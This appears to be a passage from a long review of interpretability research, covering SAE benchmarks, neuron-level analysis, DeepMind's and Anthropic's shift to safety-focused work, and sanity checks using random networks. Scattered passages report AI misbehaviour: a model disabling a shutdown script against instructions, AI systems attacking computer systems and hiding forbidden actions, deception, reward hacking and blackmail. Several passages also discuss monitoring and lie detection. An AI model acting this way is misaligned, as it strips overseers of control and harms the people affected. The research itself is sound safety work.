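| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | The combined score is repeatable and separates similar SAEs slightly |

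Spurious correlation removal adapts the experiment with biographies by choosing latents automatically instead of having a person read the descriptions. It did badly in the audit. To test it, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, which are possible only on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provided a generator of activations from 16,384 known features, with realistic correlations and superposition. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and added a perfect one, whose latents were true features by construction. At its usual setting, which switches off ten latents, the metric ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it switched off 500, its correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features was −0.64. For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting, the correlation was −0.03, so its scores were almost unrelated to how well an SAE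 matched the true features.

On a real language model, the scores on both tests with 500 latents switched off fell as the SAE was trained. A developer who trusted these scores would conclude that it was better not to train the SAE.

Many of the other tests could not reliably rank similar SAEs. Developers mostly compare small variations on one design, so Chanin trained four such variants from three random starting points each. On many of the tests, a different variant won from each starting point. Only seven of the 34 scores distinguished the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The more meaningful scores were mostly too noisy to guide developers' decisions, and the meaning of the precise ones was unclear. The success of SAE-probes suggests that more data would solve part of the problem. Even so, a test that does well on synthetic activations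 may fail on a real model, whose features might not be sparse directions.

Other benchmarks compare SAEs with different kinds of methods. RAVEL began as one of these in 2024, and SAEBench later adopted it. A typical task is to alter a model's activation for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. RAVEL scores a method on how well it changes the intended fact (cause) and preserves the others (isolation). In the original comparison by Jing Huang and colleagues, a method that learned its directions from labelled examples performed best.

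AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in 2025, scores methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. For detection, the best method used the difference between average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

Aaron Mueller and colleagues published MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in the same year. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in a sum. Methods that estimate or learn the importance of each connection did best at finding circuits. A method trained on labelled examples did best at finding intermediate results, and SAE latents did no better at that task than the individual entries of the activation vector.

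All three benchmarks specify the target in advance, which favors methods that can learn from examples of it. Their results are good evidence against using SAEs for detection and control when such examples exist. None of the benchmarks measures how often a method finds something its user did not expect, so they barely test the best argument for SAEs.

### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a clear case in the Matching Pursuit SAE, which has a more elaborate encoder that chooses its latents step by step. It reconstructed the synthetic activations better by exploiting the noise that superposition creates, without learning the true features. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstructions would have looked like progress.

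Interpretability scores have the same weakness. The usual score averages, over all latents, how well a written description predicts when each latent is active. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE with 100,000 latents, of which 96,000 each respond to one rare pair of words. The other 4,000 are always active, mean nothing to a human reader, and do all the reconstruction. If the rare latents score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.96. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would bring the score close to zero.

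The team therefore recommended the weighted score and altered the training loss to discourage latents that are active too often. A reader objected that some of these latents might correspond to something real in the model that is active often and hard to describe. Splitting them into latents that are active less often could improve the score while making the SAE a less accurate representation of the model. One of the researchers agreed that this was quite plausible.

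Good results on tasks with practical value can also mislead. Google DeepMind recommends testing methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress on a larger goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on a different distribution of data, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal.

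In one variation of their test on harmful prompts, Smith and colleagues added the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's training data. This made no significant difference. If it had raised the score, the most likely reason would have been that the SAE had adapted to those prompts, and the result would have been weak evidence about SAEs in general. The held-out jailbreaks offered some protection against mistaking such adaptation for a general improvement, but only as long as the researchers did not use results on them to choose between designs. The test was also limited because the ordinary probe scored 0.999, so a better method could hardly have scored higher.

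### Single neurons as a baseline

The case for SAEs rested on the belief that a model's own neurons are too polysemantic to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged that belief, reporting that neurons in multi-layer perceptrons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

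In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. In models of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

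Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with measurements on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Values simulated from the descriptions also repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, at least where its activation was strong.

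The 2.9 per cent figure has the same problem as loss recovered, since nobody has established how small the rise must be for the remaining neurons to explain the model. It also comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss for 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, even though the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Someone who has to read the neurons cares about the number rather than the share. The simulation and prediction tests are better evidence because a vague description would fail them, although random text is an easy comparison.

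On 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a direct test of whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used neurons from open models as detectors and as steering vectors, which is possible because each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. They selected the neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, and trained nothing.

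The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. They also helped show that most tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

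The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offers an explanation of why neurons work better than their reputation suggests. Earlier researchers mostly looked at which inputs activate a neuron, and found unrelated ones. Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron adds to the model's activation. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel author John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

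Work on SAEs continues. Google DeepMind has released a second Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models, which is hosted on Neuronpedia (2026), a public library of interpretability data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new SAE design from the company's fellows. Given the neuron results, a developer would have to show that an SAE finds things in a model that a search through its neurons misses, and the standard benchmarks do not test for that. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train and discards some information, while neurons come with the model and reproduce their layer's output exactly. Loss recovered cannot justify the extra compute, because the full set of neurons scores 100 per cent by definition.

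## Google DeepMind and Anthropic move towards safety applications

Disappointment with SAEs contributed to a larger change at Google DeepMind, whose mechanistic interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team reported that its priorities had also shifted substantially, towards research that should help with safety within 18 months. Researchers now distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete or nearly complete account of a network's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and accepts partial understanding if that helps to solve it. The choice between them matters because few people do this work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60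 full-time researchers.

Stephen Casper had argued for such a change in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from February 2023. He wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether they help with a practical problem such as finding a network's flaws. He complained that the field relied on toy models and hand-picked examples, and that its tools rarely outperformed other methods at anything useful. He favoured benchmarks that require a tool to find deliberately planted flaws.

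In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for the equivalent of a highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track. He wanted it to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. A hospital MRI can find a tumour without explaining how the brain thinks, but Amodei wanted a tool that would both find a model's problems and explain how the model works. Much of the later debate is about whether safety researchers can detect a model's problems without that explanation.

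### A goal, a proxy task and a deadline

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for its change of direction. The first is that models now deceive people, exploit flaws in their training rewards and recognise tests, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. The second is that complete reverse-engineering still looks far off, partly because redundant pathways make ablation results hard to interpret. Reasoning models make it harder still, because they choose each token partly at random, and the long chain of thought they write before answering spreads the computation over thousands of passes through the network instead of one.

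The team first chooses a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, as a step towards a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It then chooses a proxy task on today's models. It considers a task good if success would convince the researchers themselves that they had got closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to identify hidden aims in future systems, a suitable task is to plant a known aim in a model and test whether investigators who have not been told about it can find it.

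A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which the team supervised, shows how this works. The long-term goal was to control what a model learns from training data containing a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained the cue, and to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, the researchers succeeded by ablating, during training, the part of the activations that represented the unwanted concept. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

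For projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task, the team recommends setting a time limit in advance. The team itself tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Within the time limit, researchers can follow whatever interests them, but at the end they have to look for a proxy task that their findings help with. They may choose the task after seeing the findings. If they cannot find one, they should stop or extend the project once, with another fixed limit.

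The team also advises them to start in a setting that resembles future AI systems. It excludes toy models, very small language models and model organisms from its list of such settings, and wants projects that use these to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. The research on group arithmetic would have had to meet this higher standard. Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, who wrote the first of those papers with Lawrence Chan, are among the eight signatories of the new strategy.

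The team learned from an experiment on shutdown that researchers on any project should try the simplest methods first, including ones that do not use the model's internals. A model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". The team read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

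The team answered the question in this case by reading and rewriting prompts, and stopped there. The evidence fits confusion well, although a model with a slight preference for staying switched on might also comply once the instructions clearly required it to. The method also relies on the model writing down its real reasons. The team says it no longer considers white-box methods inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, because both can mislead. In its view, rigour comes from trying to falsify a hypothesis with several kinds of evidence.

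Nanda, who leads the team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case where simple prompting was not enough. Anthropic had used a steering vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness in a pre-release audit. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but the vector worked well enough to be useful.

### Predictions as tests of understanding

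Proxy tasks can be experiments as well as engineering problems. According to Google DeepMind, researchers who want to understand a phenomenon can use their hypothesis to predict the result of an experiment and then run it. If a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, ablating that direction should make the model answer requests it normally refuses. If a model acts deceptively because of one ambiguous instruction, a small change to that instruction should stop the deception.

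Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, used this approach to study what reasoning training adds to a language model. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version before that training, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Most of the large differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but could not identify when to do so.

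To test the idea, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, the reasoning model decided only when to backtrack, and a steering vector made the base model do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is much better evidence than the original observation about "Wait", because the hybrid would have failed if the base model could not use the extra chances to correct itself.

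The team wants such predictions to be about a model's behaviour rather than interpretability concepts. For example, it would give little weight to a report that an SAE latent is causally important and appears to represent evaluation awareness, but more to evidence that a vector made from prompts about evaluation changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

However, an explanation can make successful predictions and still be incomplete. The coset account of the group networks passed its tests but left out much of their structure. A successful prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only if the competing explanations predict a different result, and researchers using DeepMind's method have to think of those explanations themselves.

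Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has succeeded with fewer rules. As DeepMind describes it, the team picks an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the result, but is wary of letting them guide the research. In one project, led by Christina Lu, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, the character a chatbot plays. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. They could then ask a precise question: would keeping the activation high in that direction make the model harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities?

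A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before anyone found the direction. DeepMind accepts that looser rules make sense for Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and is often the first to examine a new frontier model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers lack that access. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from looking back at successful projects, and nobody has published failure rates for each kind of project.

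### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

For years, the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was no longer the main focus. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

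The update puts more emphasis on new needs than on how difficult it had proved to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which works less well if a model can do more of its thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. White-box monitors could detect reasoning that models don't write out, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

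Investigators also had to explain incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. They wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation had influenced the decision. To investigate, they can change parts of the context, rerun the model many times from the same point, and look for the components involved. Anthropic has begun to use AI agents for some of this work and reports early progress in locating components related to alignment problems.

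These developments complicate DeepMind's advice to begin with the chain of thought. That advice came from an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning revealed its confusion. It is still sensible to try the simplest method first, but that method is becoming less informative about the most capable models. Under DeepMind's rule, researchers should move on to more complicated methods when simple ones fail. That failure can be hard to notice, because a chain of thought may look convincing even when it omits the real reason for an action.

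Anthropic kept some basic science, but it now studies larger patterns instead of breaking a network down into its smallest parts, as the old programme did. For example, researchers study how a model represents emotions or the character it is playing, and whether it can report on its own internal states. One line of work concerns a "global workspace", a limited set of representations that a model can draw on in its reasoning and put into words. If such a set exists and researchers can locate it, they will know where to look for thoughts that a model could express but does not.

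The work on generalisation is also meant to help Anthropic anticipate how a change in training will affect a model's alignment. Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. A better theory of generalisation would help, and no detector can replace it.

### Disagreements about facts

Critics and defenders of ambitious interpretability disagree about whether anyone could understand a large network completely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the project wrongly assumes a model can be taken apart and analysed step by step, like clockwork. They see a large AI model as a complex system more like a brain, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interactions. An explanation short enough for a person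 to grasp would have to leave out most of a model that may fill a terabyte, and the omitted parts might matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out in AI Frontiers that more than a decade of research has done little to give engineers precise control of models. They recommend working from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in a model's representations. If they are right, ambitious interpretability is a poor use of effort however much time is left. DeepMind's position is milder. It regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and says only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.

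Cammarata draws the opposite lesson from the same disappointing record, arguing in an October 2026 essay that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of training a second model such as an SAE. Early results for neurons had been discouraging. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

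With better tools and newer models, Cammarata gets very different results. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks that many apparently unrelated functions arise as a neuron's original function broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were an arbitrary mixture.

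If this is right, the field has progressed slowly partly because it has studied the wrong objects, and its slow progress is weaker evidence about what is possible than Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the idea during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

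A complete explanation needs more than clear neurons, because someone also has to work out what the neurons do together. Larger models need more neurons for each token, as inneratom-ai found, so the argument that a full explanation would be too long for anyone to grasp still stands. In another reply, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's research but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also recalls that the field set out to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations and in models that do not exist yet. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not help to anticipate either kind of problem.

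Another factual dispute concerns which kind of knowledge will carry over to future AI. DeepMind expects it to be mostly knowledge about methods, because it thinks future models will differ so much from today's that facts about today's will seldom be useful, while a method that works on the best current model has a fair chance of working on the next. The team values its finding about how models represent familiar people and things more as evidence that SAEs help exploration than as evidence about hallucinations.

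Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the other view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay published days after DeepMind's. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small clue and the overall picture can be misleading. Mechanistic understanding is like using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. This would be most valuable when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may with a model that is scheming. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

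Gao's argument is strong when a method has worked on one model and a developer wants to rely on it for another. For example, nobody understood the sleeper-agent probe well enough to rely on it elsewhere. DeepMind would reply that testing the probe on more realistic cases is a quicker way to learn whether it is reliable than waiting for a full explanation. That is true as long as such cases exist, but researchers have few realistic cases of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

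### Disagreements about timing

DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years. Anthropic's horizon for much of its work is now 6 to 18 months. Someone who expects AGI that soon could decide not to work towards complete understanding, even if they believe it is possible, because it would come too late.

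A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected that the most important discoveries cannot come from this kind of planning. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had them. If they had considered only plans that would work within ten years, they might never have developed those theories, and the pressure would have made it harder to think. The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's new horizon than to DeepMind's.

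DeepMind replies that feedback would be valuable even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and researchers move faster when they can measure them. The Alignment Research Center's experience using random sampling as a benchmark partly supports this, even though its work is far from any current product. But its researchers could define that test precisely. Researchers at an earlier stage, who do not yet know the right concepts, may have nothing suitable to measure.

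The whole field need not divide its effort as the two companies do. Their teams can examine frontier models before release and investigate incidents whose records nobody else has, so they have good reason to concentrate on urgent problems. Outsiders can study neurons in open models or small trained networks about as well as the companies can. Anthropic also still supports such research through its fellows programme, where Shone and Dunlap carried out their study of neurons. They tested a claim from basic science on detection, steering and auditing, the kind of test DeepMind thinks people should use to judge ambitious work.

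### Disagreements about goals

People who agreed on the facts and the timing could still disagree about what counts as success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the field cannot pursue both understanding and measured performance, because researchers who start out wanting both will gradually choose projects that improve the score. A rising score is easy to recognise, while progress in understanding is slow and hard to demonstrate.

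The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from that text. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given statement, so the text does not explain the computation. The text can also describe thoughts the monitored model never had, which makes the NLA unreliable as a monitor. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

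DeepMind can reply that prediction is a metric for understanding, so the choice is less stark. The earlier cases support both sides, since the proofs about group networks improved understanding and the loss recovered metric did little for it. A metric is useful for this purpose only if raising the score requires more understanding. For most practical tasks it doesn't, and a team with a deadline has little reason to object. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* endorses DeepMind's shift but warns that Goodhart's law is a risk throughout the framework.

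The difference in goals matters most for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind writes that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore chose goals that do not require high confidence in an explanation. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators should be able to find out whether it was scheming or confused. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration" and considers it more tractable than proving that a model is aligned.

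This is a sensible choice for a research team, but a release decision usually requires a judgement about a model that has not yet done anything seriously wrong. Evidence about one incident can justify withdrawing or retraining a model, but the absence of such evidence can justify releasing one only if evaluators know how often their methods would miss a hidden problem. DeepMind does not promise that its programme will establish this rate. A complete explanation of a model could in principle rule out a hidden aim, so some researchers have good reason to keep pursuing one. So far, though, the most nearly complete explanations are of networks that do arithmetic or solve similarly small problems, and these networks have no hidden aims to find.

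## Random networks with plausible explanations, and people who trust them

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the scans found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested each spot separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 500 will pass. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

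*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and others, argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. The equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds a mechanism for judging film reviews in such a network, it can find mechanisms that are not there. The safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now work with partial explanations, and anyone who acts on one needs a way to check that it isn't an artefact of the method.

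### Probes

The paper's simplest demonstration uses BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The researchers recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is an easy case, because correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

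Other results survive the correction because a random network still contains information about its input. Each word has its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers pass much of that information on. The average activation for a review containing the word "awful" will differ from the average for a review without it, so a probe can learn which differences go with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

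The paper therefore compares the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each random network and calculates

*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)*.

If 3 random networks out of 100 match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, *p* is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

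On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but their advantage over probes on the random networks was not statistically significant at any layer. That advantage grew in the later layers. For identifying parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each word in the model) and the comparison measures only what the trained layers add.

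The same comparison can also support a finding. Other researchers had reported that language models represent where places are in the world. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the model builds up a representation of geography, but researchers who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with much information that was already in the embeddings.

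### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs, training them on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training, another had newly randomised weights throughout, and the third kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so an SAE had nothing consistent to find.

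They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the latent. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. For the largest model, the random and trained results overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the smaller models gave similar results.

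The latents suggest why. In the largest model, before any training, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and its description is easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many words and still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, the latents continued to respond to only one or a few words, a difference that the average description score does not show.

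Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something real in trained models, without claiming that they find nothing real there. The problem also depends on the setting. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess games.

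Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, each latent's direction stayed at its random starting point. In another, the encoder weights were random and fixed, which largely determined in advance what would activate each latent. In the third, the directions could move during training, but by no more than about 37 degrees. The table compares the paper's scores for these constrained SAEs with those for fully trained ones.

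| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifiers that read only a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about an entity without altering others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similar scores are weak evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing useful, because the partly random SAEs still learned a good deal. A direction that can turn by 37 degrees has considerable freedom, and even the stricter versions trained all their other weights. But the similarity is strong evidence against using the scores to evaluate SAEs, since a developer could not tell from them whether an SAE had learned its directions or had mostly kept the ones it started with. Chanin's audit had already found that most benchmark scores could not rank similar SAEs, and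 the scores here barely separate SAEs that differ far more.

### Causal tests

Causal methods can also produce explanations for random networks, although they look safer because the researcher changes the network and observes what happens. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

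Suppose a network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher might propose that the network first identifies the repeated name and then outputs the other one. To test this with activation patching, the researcher copies the part of the activation that supposedly stores the repeated name from a run on one sentence into a run on another. If the proposal is right, the answer should change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

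The repeated name need not correspond to particular neurons. The researcher can use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn the activation into a new list of numbers, then swap some of those numbers and convert the result back. Most researchers use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then do the task itself, by identifying the input from the activation, calculating the repeated name, and, after the swap, producing an activation that makes the later layers give the desired answer. In an experiment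 with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task, the accuracy reached 100 per cent.

Linear maps avoid the problem, but the conclusion then depends on the network storing the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, but they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests a partial answer. Researchers can give readers a much better idea of how much the network contributes by reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on both trained and random networks.

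### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even when a network has learned its task, more than one explanation may pass every test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine it uniquely. More data reduces random error but cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict exactly the same data.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team tested every possible circuit in it by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations.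 Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places that might implement it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 arrangements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

With so few neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, so the count exaggerates how different they are. But the explanations differ on which logical steps the network takes, which is what someone studying its mechanism wants to know. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

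Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use either Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is convenient, because the two always give identical predictions despite positing different underlying quantities. But two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that somebody has tried, which is how the coset account of the group networks survived its tests. This is a problem for safety work, where the untested situations are usually the ones that matter.

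Results from tiny networks may not carry over to large language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which has to learn a huge number of tasks, might also have fewer. But in the same study, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the circuits in a frontier model, so there is no direct way to find out whether the number of tasks or the size of the network matters more.

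### Three false inferences

People can easily mistake an accurate reconstruction of a model's activations for an explanation of its computation. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance. One recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Even with a complete list of a layer's features, a researcher would still have to find out what the next layer does with them.

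Showing that a circuit is sufficient also does not show that it is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input *X* is either 0 or 1, two internal components *A* and *B* both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets *B* to 0, the output still equals *X*, so *A* alone looks like the whole circuit. If the researcher sets *A* to 0 instead, *B* alone looks like the whole circuit. A preference for small circuits does not help choose between them, because they are the same size.

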